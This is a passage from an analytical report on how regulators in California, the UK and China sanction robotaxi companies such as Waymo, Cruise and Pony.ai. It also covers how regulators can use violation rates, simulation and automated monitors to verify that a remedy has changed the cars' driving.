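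Engineers reduce this risk by mixing old examples with the new ones and by testing the new model on situations that the old one handled well. But these tests can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a retrained model adds one unnecessary hard stop every 100,000 miles. A simulated test of 50,000 miles would probably not show it. Waymo drove two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that rate the error would happen 20 times a week.

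The August 2025 release shows that an update can cause a regression without making any single component worse. Waymo's new prediction method may well have been more accurate than the old one, so a test of prediction alone could have shown an improvement. Only a test of the whole system at a stopped school bus would have revealed the fault. Waymo doesn't say whether the August change involved retraining, but retraining a prediction model could easily have the same effect.

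Rules can cause regressions too. A car that never moves while a school bus's stop arm is out may block an ambulance or ignore a police officer who waves it through. However, engineers can read a rule and switch it off without changing anything else. To remove one learned behavior from a retrained model, they have to train it again or return to an older version, which may bring back faults that the new one had fixed.

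A regulator that sets a short deadline should therefore expect the company to respond with a rule or a restriction, and should probably prefer that, because retraining and releasing a model in two weeks would leave little time to look for new faults. The risk is that the company then treats the rule or restriction as the final remedy.

### Which sanctions led to which remedies

The table compares the cases in which the companies have described what they changed.

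| Violation or hazard | Pressure before the change | What the company changed | Retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | Two meetings with NHTSA | Switched off a function | Almost certainly not |
| Waymo and school buses, November 2025 | Citations and a federal investigation | Put staying still ahead of clearing the way, with "other enhancements" | Not stated, and unnecessary for the main change |
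| Waymo and flooded roads, April 2026 | No sanction in the chronology | Weather limits and maps | Not for the interim remedy |
| Waymo and freeway construction, spring 2026 | Repeated incidents, with no sanction known | Restricted freeway driving, then changed priorities and improved recognition | Probably, for recognition |

Citations, investigations and the threat of a recall don't seem to favor one kind of remedy over another. They can give a company information and a reason to hurry, and a company in a hurry tends to choose whatever its engineers can change fastest. Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the flood, while its school-bus repair took weeks. The strongest hints of retraining are the improved recognition of construction zones and the recordings of school-bus lights. In both cases the cars apparently needed better perception, and no regulator had ordered Waymo to retrain.

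A regulator would also struggle to order retraining in a useful way. It would have to specify the data, the objective and the test, and the company could follow the order exactly and still have cars that pass school buses, so it makes more sense to require a result. An agency with power over the permit can directly restrict where or when the cars may drive and check that the company obeys. Austin's school district had no such power, so it could only ask the company to accept a restriction.

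Regulators could at least find out what companies do. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe every design change since March 2020 that might relate to passing school buses, with the date, the reason and the software versions before and after. Complete answers would probably show whether Waymo had retrained a model, but the public may never see them. In a separate investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA released a public copy of the company's answers with a blank space under "Response 4". NHTSA could protect trade secrets and still publish one line for each remedy, stating whether the company had changed a model, a rule, the operating scope or the work of its staff.

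## Permit restrictions and suspensions

A recall makes a company repair its software, but the company usually decides where its cars drive in the meantime. An agency that issues permits can keep the cars off some or all roads until it accepts the repair. The California DMV has used this power against three companies since it began issuing driverless permits in 2018. Pony.ai fixed a coding error, Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and Waymo is still trying to regain access to the state's freeways.

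### What the DMV can do, and when

The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit. A suspension stops all activity under the permit until the DMV lifts it. After a revocation, a company would presumably have to apply again, which under the April 2026 rules could mean another 50,000 miles of testing with a driver in the car.

The California DMV can restrict or suspend a permit without showing that a car broke a traffic law. The California State Assembly's background paper lists several specific grounds, such as ignoring the department's preliminary request for information or receiving a federal out-of-service order. It also lists a general ground, that the DMV has good cause to think a company's testing creates an unreasonable risk of injury.

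The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately when the risk is serious, and "there is no set time for a suspension" (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The company can object only afterward; Cruise had five days to challenge its suspension, according to Times of San Diego.

A robotaxi company usually holds more than one permit, so the DMV has to choose which ones to restrict or suspend. Its 2026 freeway order against Waymo covered both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If the order had covered only deployment, Waymo could presumably have kept testing empty driverless cars on freeways. The CPUC can also act separately. It suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers after the DMV acted, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless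 Taxis in San Francisco*.

To get a permit sanction lifted, a company has to convince the DMV that it has fixed the problem, and it loses business every day until it does. This condition makes the sanction a demand for repair as well as an order to stop. In a disputed recall, by contrast, NHTSA has to prove in court that a defect exists.

The earlier example of cars that make an illegal turn shows how strong this pressure can be. Repairing the software cost the company $230,000 over twenty months, including slower trips. Suppose the DMV banned its cars from the affected intersections until it repaired the fault, and the ban cost r dollars a month in lost business. The company would have no more fines or injury claims to avoid, because its cars would no longer be making the turn. It would repair the software if

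20 × r > 230,000

which means that r must be more than $11,500 a month. The chance that the police notice a violation no longer matters.

But avoiding those intersections cost the company only $6,000 a month in longer trips. A ban limited to them would stop the violations without making the repair worthwhile, and the company might accept the ban until it replaced the whole system. A wider ban would put more pressure on the company but would also take away more harmless rides.

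### Pony.ai's rounding error

In October 2021, one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. According to the Assembly's paper, small rounding differences in the software's calculations caused a diagnostic check to report wrongly that the car had lost track of its position. The check shut down the automated driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

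Pony.ai corrected the code immediately after the crash and later recalled the three affected cars. NHTSA accepted the repair. The DMV was more cautious. It let the company resume testing by late 2022, but only with a safety driver.

The company would probably have made the repair without the suspension, because a company whose test car has just crashed into a sign has strong reason to find the error. The suspension kept the other cars off the road during that search, and the safety-driver condition protected the public in case the repair was incomplete. The DMV also sanctioned Pony.ai over its test drivers, a problem that changing the code could not solve. The company has since moved its operations out of California.

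### Cruise: the crash and the concealment

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

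Pulling over was the wrong response here because someone was under the car. It is normally sensible after a collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. In Waymo's similar school-bus fault, the software also prioritized clearing the way over staying still.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV found in its order suspending driverless testing that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which "may have caused" further injury (California DMV, 2023). The Drive reports that Cruise provided the rest of the video only after the DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. The DMV suspended both permits on October 24.

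California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) cites two provisions of the state's regulations as grounds for suspending Cruise's deployment permit. In a public explanation quoted by Times of San Diego, the department also gave two reasons, that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. The DMV based the testing order on the information Cruise had omitted, saying the omission had made it harder to evaluate the cars' safety in time.

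It's hard to tell how the DMV would have treated the car's driving if Cruise hadn't concealed anything. When the department found out about the dragging, it learned both that the car had behaved much worse than it had thought and that Cruise had left this out, and either could have justified a suspension. The DMV had known about the crash for three weeks and let Cruise keep operating, but that may not mean the concealment was decisive, because for part of that time it didn't know about the dragging.

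The August incidents better show how the DMV treated bad driving that a company had not concealed. InsideEVs reported that after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the department asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise kept its permits. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of violations, but it doesn't address any particular fault. However, nobody had been dragged under a car in August, so the cases differ in harm as well as honesty.

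The problems also called for different remedies. Cruise recalled its software to change how its cars respond after a collision. Such an update can stop a car from pulling over with a person underneath, but it can't make staff disclose everything they know to a regulator. Cruise could only address that by changing its people and procedures, and the DMV would have had to decide whether to believe that the company had changed.

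NHTSA, the CPUC and federal prosecutors each later fined Cruise for giving investigators misleading or incomplete accounts. The fines were small compared with the loss of the business. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

The suspension therefore prevented further violations by Cruise's driverless cars in California, but it didn't lead to a robotaxi service with better-behaved cars. It may not have been the only reason for the closure, since robotaxis were expensive to develop and General Motors might have given up on them anyway. General Motors still uses some of the technology in its driver-assistance system.

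The case also shows why a regulator needs sanctions milder than a full suspension. Suppose that telling the truth about a crash would cost a company $10 million in lost business, and that a company that hides it has a 50% chance of being caught. Hiding it pays unless the penalty for getting caught is more than $20 million. If the company would lose its permit even after an honest report, the DMV has little left to threaten it with. A milder restriction for honest companies makes honesty more attractive, provided the DMV still suspends companies that lie.

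The DMV gained formal power to impose such restrictions only in April 2026, and its restriction on Waymo's freeway driving appears to be the first major use of that power.

### Waymo's freeway driving in 2026

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. The table lists the main events of the following year, based mostly on NHTSA's recall reports and Rivers's account of the November recall.

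| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into a Bay Area work zone | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 8 to 17 | Waymo decided on a recall and filed it (26E-035) | The recall covered 3,871 cars |
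| June 16 to 29 | Waymo sent out new software | Freeway driving began to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated its software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents | The DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo filed another recall (26E-086) | The recall covered 4,488 cars, with no final remedy yet |

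Waymo imposed the spring restrictions itself (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). The June recall report attributes both decisions to the company's Field Safety Committee.

The DMV later made this less clear by saying that the November incidents had happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed May 18, as quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify who had imposed the restrictions. But the Assembly's paper, written for a hearing three weeks after the May incident, lists only two DMV actions against driverless-car companies, the ones against Pony.ai and Cruise. The DMV may have pressed Waymo informally, but it almost certainly didn't issue an order in May.

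### Why the June repair did not last

The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents had different causes, which helps explain why Waymo needed to restrict freeway driving twice in the spring. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs for planned closures, a problem Waymo could address with better information about upcoming roadwork. In the Bay Area, the cars either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, and a list of planned closures wouldn't necessarily correct either error.

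The June software addressed recognition, priorities and speed. In its original recall report, which NHTSA also published, Waymo promised only "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". Waymo gave the details on July 2, after the software had reached every driverless car.

Waymo probably returned to freeways gradually. According to the amended report, it "began to resume" freeway operations on June 25, but *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) described the restart as news on July 29. Waymo may have begun with test drives or a few cars and opened freeways to most passengers about a month later.

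The incidents in the November recall begin on October 1, though that may only be the date from which Waymo chose to count. If Waymo had no incidents in August and September and then eleven in six weeks, that would suggest a regression in a later release, or more exposure as Waymo used more freeways and more cars, rather than a repair that never worked. The November recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so some of the incidents may have involved cars that never had the original fault.

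Waymo's next repair failed much faster. On November 6 it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that the update kept cars away from known closures instead of teaching them to recognize cones, so they would still need to recognize any other closures when they reached them. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

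### The freeway ban

The DMV based its order on two incidents in the Bay Area. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers removed crash debris. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

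The department's public statements don't mention the three incidents of November 9. They may have happened in another state, or the DMV may not have known about them when it wrote the order. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept when eleven occurred in six weeks.

The order lets the DMV, rather than Waymo, decide when the cars are ready. In June, Waymo examined its own repair and put its cars back on freeways. The ban will stay in place until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", according to a DMV spokesman quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, so correcting how the cars respond to cones may not be enough.

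This should lead to a more thorough repair than the June recall did, since the DMV can refuse evidence that Waymo's own committee might have accepted. It could also lead to a long delay, because the DMV has published no test that Waymo must pass, so the company can't be sure how much evidence is enough.

Waymo also needs freeway driving to produce that evidence. It says it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The specialists reduce the danger, but their interventions make the results harder to interpret. If a specialist brakes before a closed lane, engineers have to work out from the logs or in simulation whether the car would have stopped by itself.

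Unlike parking tickets, the ban costs Waymo revenue. Freeway access had shortened trips on the San Francisco Peninsula that used to take 45 minutes or more than an hour, and Inquisitr reports that customers will now pay more because of the longer routes. Waymo's rides already cost more on average than those with human Uber or Lyft drivers. Until Waymo satisfies the DMV, some airport passengers will presumably choose a faster car with a human driver.

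Waymo extended the pause to Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day the ban took effect, although the DMV has no authority in those cities. The cars share software, so Waymo had little reason to think they were safer on freeways elsewhere. Waymo would also have had trouble defending itself in court if a car had hit a worker in Phoenix after California had called the same driving "an imminent hazard".

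Paoletto and others reported that the pause became public on November 17, six days after it began. Until then, passengers presumably noticed longer rides without knowing why.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned police hand signals and followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished the repair for that recall, but the other, about closed freeway lanes, had no final remedy. By early December 2026, neither Waymo nor the DMV appeared to have announced when the cars would return to freeways.

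No one can tell whether the ban has produced a lasting repair until Waymo's cars return. Waymo's own restrictions in the spring also kept the cars out of closed freeway lanes, but only while those restrictions were in place.

### Tesla's product names

The DMV's marketing case against Tesla shows how closely a remedy follows the violation. The department accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", since a driver must constantly supervise both systems. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California, which are separate from permits to operate driverless cars.

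Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV didn't carry out the suspension. The threat of losing sales in such a large market was enough to make Tesla drop a name it had defended for years. But the cars drove as they had before, because the violation was in the advertising and Tesla could end it without changing the software.

The name change could still affect safety. A driver who understands that a system needs supervision may watch the road more closely, and NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot found that inattention contributed to many crashes. But the name is more likely to influence new buyers than people who have used the system for years. It also doesn't help when a car runs a red light too quickly for an attentive driver to react.

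A regulator that wants a company's cars to drive differently has to make the company's license depend on how they drive. The DMV did this with Waymo by demanding evidence about construction zones. With Tesla, it asked for honest marketing instead, and Tesla complied.

### The safety cost of taking cars off the road

The main objection to suspensions is that they may cause more injuries than they prevent. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. If that is right and a suspension sends passengers back to human drivers, more people will be hurt.

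Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on its estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on similar trips. Public data provide only a rough check. Companies have reported 218 injury crashes involving driverless technology to NHTSA since 2021, according to the Assembly's paper. Of these, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones, along with two deaths. These counts cover several companies and don't show who was at fault or how the cars compare with human drivers.

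The evidence on deaths is statistically weaker than the evidence for Waymo's claim about injuries, because fatal crashes are much rarer than injury crashes. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or 80 million miles per death. Waymo has driven a little over 200 million miles. Over that distance, average human drivers would have been involved in about 2.5 deaths, and they would have had none about 8% of the time by chance.

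An average over all driving is also weak evidence of how the cars perform on freeways, where Waymo had offered public rides for only a year, with interruptions. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous fault. Even hundreds of uneventful rides wouldn't reveal how a car behaves with a person trapped underneath. Assemblymember Phil Ting rode in a Cruise car the week before the 2023 suspension and found it "safe/cautious", but he supported the DMV's decision.

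The harm from the freeway ban depends mostly on how many passengers switch to human drivers. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. As an invented example, suppose the ban shifts another 25,000 10-mile trips a week to human drivers, who have two injury crashes per million miles. They would have 0.5 injury crashes a week on those trips. If Waymo's 82% reduction also held on freeways, its cars would have had 0.09. The ban would then cause about 21 additional injury crashes a year.

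That has to be weighed against the danger to construction workers. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in the spring and autumn of 2026 without a collision. This is reassuring, but 24 is a small number. If each entry had a 12% chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24 entries. Several cars also entered the same work zone together, so the entries weren't independent, and the true risk may be higher or lower than this calculation suggests.

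On these assumptions, a permanent freeway ban could plausibly cause more injuries than it prevented. Most of the additional crashes would probably be minor, while a car that hits a worker on foot at freeway speed is likely to kill them. But the objection still matters, and it gets stronger the longer the ban lasts. A temporary ban that leads to a reliable repair is much easier to defend, because the additional crashes stop when the cars return and the repair continues to make them safer.

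A restriction now could also prevent a much larger loss of service later. If a Waymo car killed a construction worker after regulators had ignored two dozen warnings, the public might demand that all the cars come off the road. The Assembly's paper cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The argument is speculative, but Cruise's history makes the risk more than theoretical.

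The most practical reply is to make the restriction narrow. The freeway ban left Waymo's service on surface streets intact, whereas the 2023 suspension stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars. The DMV can restrict operating hours, so it could perhaps have made the freeway ban even narrower by applying it only at night, when road crews do much of their work. Whether a night ban would have prevented most of the incidents depends on when they happened, which Waymo knows from its logs.

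A narrow restriction works only if the fault is tied to a place, a time or some other condition that the DMV can specify. The DMV could address a problem with closed freeway lanes by barring the cars from freeways, and a problem with floods by barring them from driving in heavy rain. Cruise's cars could have dragged a person on any street at any hour, so limiting where or when they drove would not have contained that fault. Even with its current powers, the DMV would probably have had to require a human driver in every car again or stop the cars until Cruise had changed the software.

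## How a regulator can tell that behavior has changed

A regulator that has taken a company's cars off the road has to decide when to let them back, and after a recall it has to decide whether the remedy worked. Both decisions require a verified change in behavior, not just confirmation that the company has sent out new software. A verified change means that the cars break the rule in a smaller share of the situations where it applies, under conditions like those of the original violations, and that the remedy has caused no new faults elsewhere. The conditions matter because a car that stops reliably for school buses on wide, sunny roads may still pass them on a dark two-lane street.

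### Rates instead of counts

Suppose a fleet illegally passed stopped school buses 12 times in 4,000 encounters before a remedy, and 18 times in 12,000 encounters a year later, when it had many more cars. The rate fell by half, from 3 violations per 1,000 encounters to 1.5, but news coverage would probably say the problem was getting worse because the count rose from 12 to 18.

A low violation count can also mislead. While California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, they will have no closed-lane violations there, whether or not the software has improved.

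Violations per mile are a poor substitute for violations per encounter. If a company starts running its cars all night, its mileage may double while its encounters with school buses stay the same. Its violations per mile would then halve even though the cars drive no better.

Even a correctly measured rate can fall by chance. Suppose the regulator in the first example had checked early, after only 2,000 encounters, and found three violations. That is also 1.5 per 1,000, half the old rate. If the remedy had done nothing, each of the 15 violations across the two periods would have had a one-in-three chance of occurring in the second, which had a third of the encounters. The second period would then have had three or fewer violations about 21% of the time, so the regulator should keep counting.

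Regulators also tend to step in after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever anyone does. This improvement can easily be mistaken for the effect of a company's remedy or a regulator's sanction. Comparing the new rate with the rate over a long earlier period, instead of with the worst month, reduces the problem.

### The rule of three

The ideal result after a remedy is no violations at all, but the true rate could still be above zero. If a car breaks the rule in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

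(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system's true violation rate were higher than 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of going n encounters without a violation. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company therefore needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or more if any violations occur.

| Violations observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
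|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The same arithmetic shows why a period without violations is weak evidence of a repair. A fleet that averages one violation a month has a 37% chance of having none in a given month, even if nothing has been fixed. That chance falls to 5% over three months, provided exposure stays the same. Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 covers a summer vacation, when few school buses were running.

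School buses also show how long verification can take. Suppose each car meets a stopped school bus once every five school days (an invented figure). Waymo's fleet of about 4,500 cars would then have 900 encounters a day, and could reach the 3,000 clean encounters needed to support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 within four school days. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost one violation every school day, so a regulator would probably want a rate closer to 1 in 100,000. Supporting that lower rate would take 300,000 clean encounters, which would take about 333 school days, or nearly two school years.

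Rarer situations take just as long to check, even with a looser target. If the car asks a remote agent for help at one stopped bus in 100, the fleet has nine such encounters a day. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them end in a violation would also take 333 school days.

The company will have replaced its software many times by then. Strictly speaking, the count should restart with each release, because an update can make behavior worse, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. A regulator could accept evidence from earlier releases if the company shows that the relevant behavior hasn't changed, but it would then be relying on an assumption it can't check with the arithmetic.

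The rule of three also requires the encounters to be independent. Seven cars that pass the same bus on the same morning provide much less information than seven cars that meet different buses in different places, since whatever causes one car to make a mistake will probably affect the others. The 3,000 encounters should therefore cover many locations, times of day and types of bus.

### What simulation and track tests add

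Engineers can simulate as many rare encounters as they need. They can replay the original violation with the new software, then vary the lighting, the bus and the traffic thousands of times. However, 3,000 simulated runs without a violation put an upper bound on the violation rate only in the simulator. If the simulated stop arms are easier to detect than real ones, the rate on real roads could be much higher.

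Simulated tests are more useful for rejecting a bad remedy than for confirming a good one, because a single realistic failure may be enough to reject it. *ROMAN* (2026) describes a program that searches for traffic scenarios in which a driving system breaks the law. It uses 81 formulas that express Chinese traffic rules. The researchers chose common, important rules that they could translate into formulas, so a driving system could pass every check and still break a rule outside the set.

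A regulator should also ask for tests of the specific rule that the cars broke, since a good overall score can hide a single fault. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) notes that planning software can score well on recent benchmarks and still violate basic traffic regulations, because those benchmarks only partly cover the rules. The software often learns from recordings of expert drivers, in which unusual legal situations are rare.

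Track tests use real sensors and real buses, so they avoid some of the simulator's errors, but they are slow. Completing 150 clean runs would show only that the violation rate on the track was below 2%. The best use of a track is probably to check whether the cars detect real stop arms as well as the simulation assumes. A company could then release the software to part of the fleet and count encounters on the road.

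### Sources of evidence

A regulator can learn about violations from several kinds of records, which miss different things.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Nearly every encounter, with sensor data and the software version | Objects the software failed to recognize, and anything the company withholds |
| Mandatory crash reports | Collisions | Violations that don't end in a collision |
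| Police notices | Violations that an officer sees | Exposure, and violations when no officer is nearby |
| Third-party cameras | Violations in view of the camera, whatever the car's software detected | Other places, and the cause of the violation |
| Automated monitors | Violations and encounters, continuously | Laws too vague to express as formulas |

Of these sources, only company logs already cover exposure for a whole fleet, so a regulator can hardly do without them. But the company controls the logs, and Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash showed the risk of relying on a company's version of events. Even an honest company can undercount, because a search of the logs for school buses won't find an encounter in which the software didn't recognize the bus.

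Cameras on school buses can record violations that the company's own search misses, so a regulator can use them to audit the company's logs. Suppose the cameras record 20 violations and the search finds 15 of them. The search then probably finds about 75% of violations, so if it finds 60 across the fleet, the true total is likely to be around 80. This assumes that violations near the cameras are typical, which they may not be if the cars detect buses better in some cities than in others.

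Crash reports are much weaker evidence that behavior has changed. A regulator that relied on them could have missed all of Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026, because none caused a collision.

*No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated monitor that compares a car's movements with formal versions of the law. Each law has a trigger and a test. For a school bus, the trigger could be an extended stop arm nearby, and the test could be whether the car stays still until the arm folds back. A regulator could count each trigger as an encounter and each failed test as a violation, which would directly give the rate of violations per encounter.

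The monitor designed by Yu and colleagues runs in the car, so it covers the whole trip, unlike a roadside camera. But like a written driving rule, it works only if the car perceives its surroundings correctly. The law can also be vague. Chinese traffic regulations require drivers in some situations to "not hinder" others, but don't define the phrase. Someone has to choose a threshold, such as how hard another driver has to brake before it counts as hindering, and a company and a regulator could reasonably choose different ones.

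### Twenty driving systems and Chinese traffic law

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) shows what an automated monitor can find. The researchers monitored 20 driving systems from research institutions during a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads, and the researchers added virtual traffic to what the systems perceived. They designed 15 urban scenarios to provoke violations, based on situations in which human drivers often break the law. A monitor in the trunk received the positions of the car and the virtual traffic in real time and checked them against the law.

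To make the law checkable, the researchers divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and matched each to the conditions in which it applies, such as a work zone or a solid white line. Their software retrieves a provision only when the scenario meets all its conditions, and a language model then turns the provision into a list of what the car must and must not do.

The monitor detected illegal driving across lane markings in 17 of the 20 systems (85%). Some crossed double yellow lines or changed lanes over a solid white line, and others kept straddling dashed lines. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at intersections without signals, and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects to avoid, and don't represent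 who legally has priority.

These percentages count a system that crossed one line illegally the same as a system that did so in every scenario, so they are not violation rates. The study also gives no figure for human drivers in the same scenarios, and research systems may drive worse than commercial robotaxis. Even passing all 15 scenarios would have been weak evidence, because a system that did so could still break the law in up to 18% of similar situations, if the scenarios are treated as independent encounters.

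Experts confirmed the monitor's findings in the field test. The automatic reading of the law was less reliable. In a separate test, its lists of required and prohibited behavior scored 0.73 and 0.77 out of 1 for word overlap with lists the researchers wrote by hand. These scores were about twice those of the best alternative they tried, but a regulator would still need a lawyer to check the lists before using them to penalize anyone.

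The design could be very useful after a recall because virtual traffic can't hurt anyone and a regulator could repeat the same scenario almost exactly before and after the remedy. The monitor had the positions of the virtual vehicles without having to detect them, but on an ordinary street it would have to rely on sensors, with the same risk of missing something as the driving system.

### California's safety case

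Regulators can collect this evidence only if they have the legal power to demand it. The California DMV's April 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles require 50,000 miles of test driving in each of two phases, one with a safety driver and one without. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Some of the rules took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

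The mileage requirement can detect only frequent faults. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a given violation shows that it happens less than about once every 17,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would commit the violation about 120 times a week. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case, and the quality of that assurance depends on how critically the DMV reads the case.

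The DMV's new data reports are more useful for checking a remedy. They cover miles traveled, system failures, hard braking and immobilized cars. If a remedy made cars brake for every flashing light, the reports would probably show it. But the DMV's description of the reports doesn't mention encounters with school buses or closed lanes, so the department may have to request those numbers separately.

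Some California rules are easy to verify because they contain a measurable limit. Local emergency officials can now declare a temporary no-entry zone, and a company then has two minutes to direct its driverless cars to leave. The DMV can check compliance by comparing the time of the order with the company's records.

### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom has the most complete design on paper. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". A vehicle drives "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so the standard concerns the rate of infractions, though the Act doesn't set a numerical limit. An infraction is anything that would be an offense, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been driving.

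After an infraction, the government can send the company responsible for the vehicle a compliance notice, which requires action to make similar infractions less likely. The notice can specify a result and leave the method to the company. For example, it could require fewer than one illegal school-bus pass per 100,000 encounters, without saying whether to retrain a model or add a rule. If the company doesn't comply, the government can impose a penalty that grows every day until it does. The government can also restrict or suspend an authorization after a single infraction.

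The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government demand information about why a vehicle committed an infraction. A company that gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, commits a crime unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of an incident that then kills or seriously injures someone.

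Senior managers who consent to the offense are also guilty. So is the person the company has named as responsible for the information, unless that person took all reasonable precautions. Personal liability partly answers the objection that fines fall on shareholders instead of on the people who could prevent the next violation. But the threat of prison might also make staff more cautious about what they write down, which would make investigators' work harder.

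The Act also provides for evidence that doesn't come from the company. The government can require police forces and local authorities to report incidents, and it must publish an annual assessment of how authorized vehicles perform.

None of this has a track record yet. The provisions on authorization, compliance notices and candor were not in force in the official text dated May 31, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the full regulations are planned for 2027. The government also can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until its statement of safety principles takes effect. It was still consulting on a draft in the summer, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

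Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the Wayve cars on Uber in London operate under private-hire licenses, which require a human driver. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since May 15, 2026, but nobody had used it by September.

### China's control of updates

China requires carmakers to get regulatory approval before releasing over-the-air updates related to autonomous driving, so that they can't use the updates to conceal defects, Insurance Journal reported in September 2025. That month, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 sedans to update an assisted-driving feature that might not give enough warning in extreme situations. In the United States, Tesla apparently fixed a problem with red lights at one Maryland intersection without a recall.

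China's main rules on updates come from a government notice in force since February 28, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. A draft from August 2025 would go further and prohibit companies from releasing updates they haven't filed with the regulator or tested thoroughly (Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*).

Requiring approval before release gives the regulator a record of every relevant change, which would help it find the version that introduced a fault. But it can delay repairs. If Waymo's school-bus fix had needed a month for approval, cars running the old software would have kept passing buses unless the company had restricted them. Approval also comes before the regulator can see how the software behaves on the road, so it still has to count violations after release.

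China is adding more requirements. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, lists a mandatory standard for software updates that has applied to applications for approval of new vehicle types since July 1, 2026. A mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems takes effect a year later. A draft revision of the national traffic law would also require automated vehicles to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before the government allows their production or import. If an automated vehicle broke the law, the manufacturer or importer would have to take responsibility or prove that the automated driving function wasn't involved. The revision and the standard for the compliance test were both still drafts in November 2026.

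### UN rules on software updates

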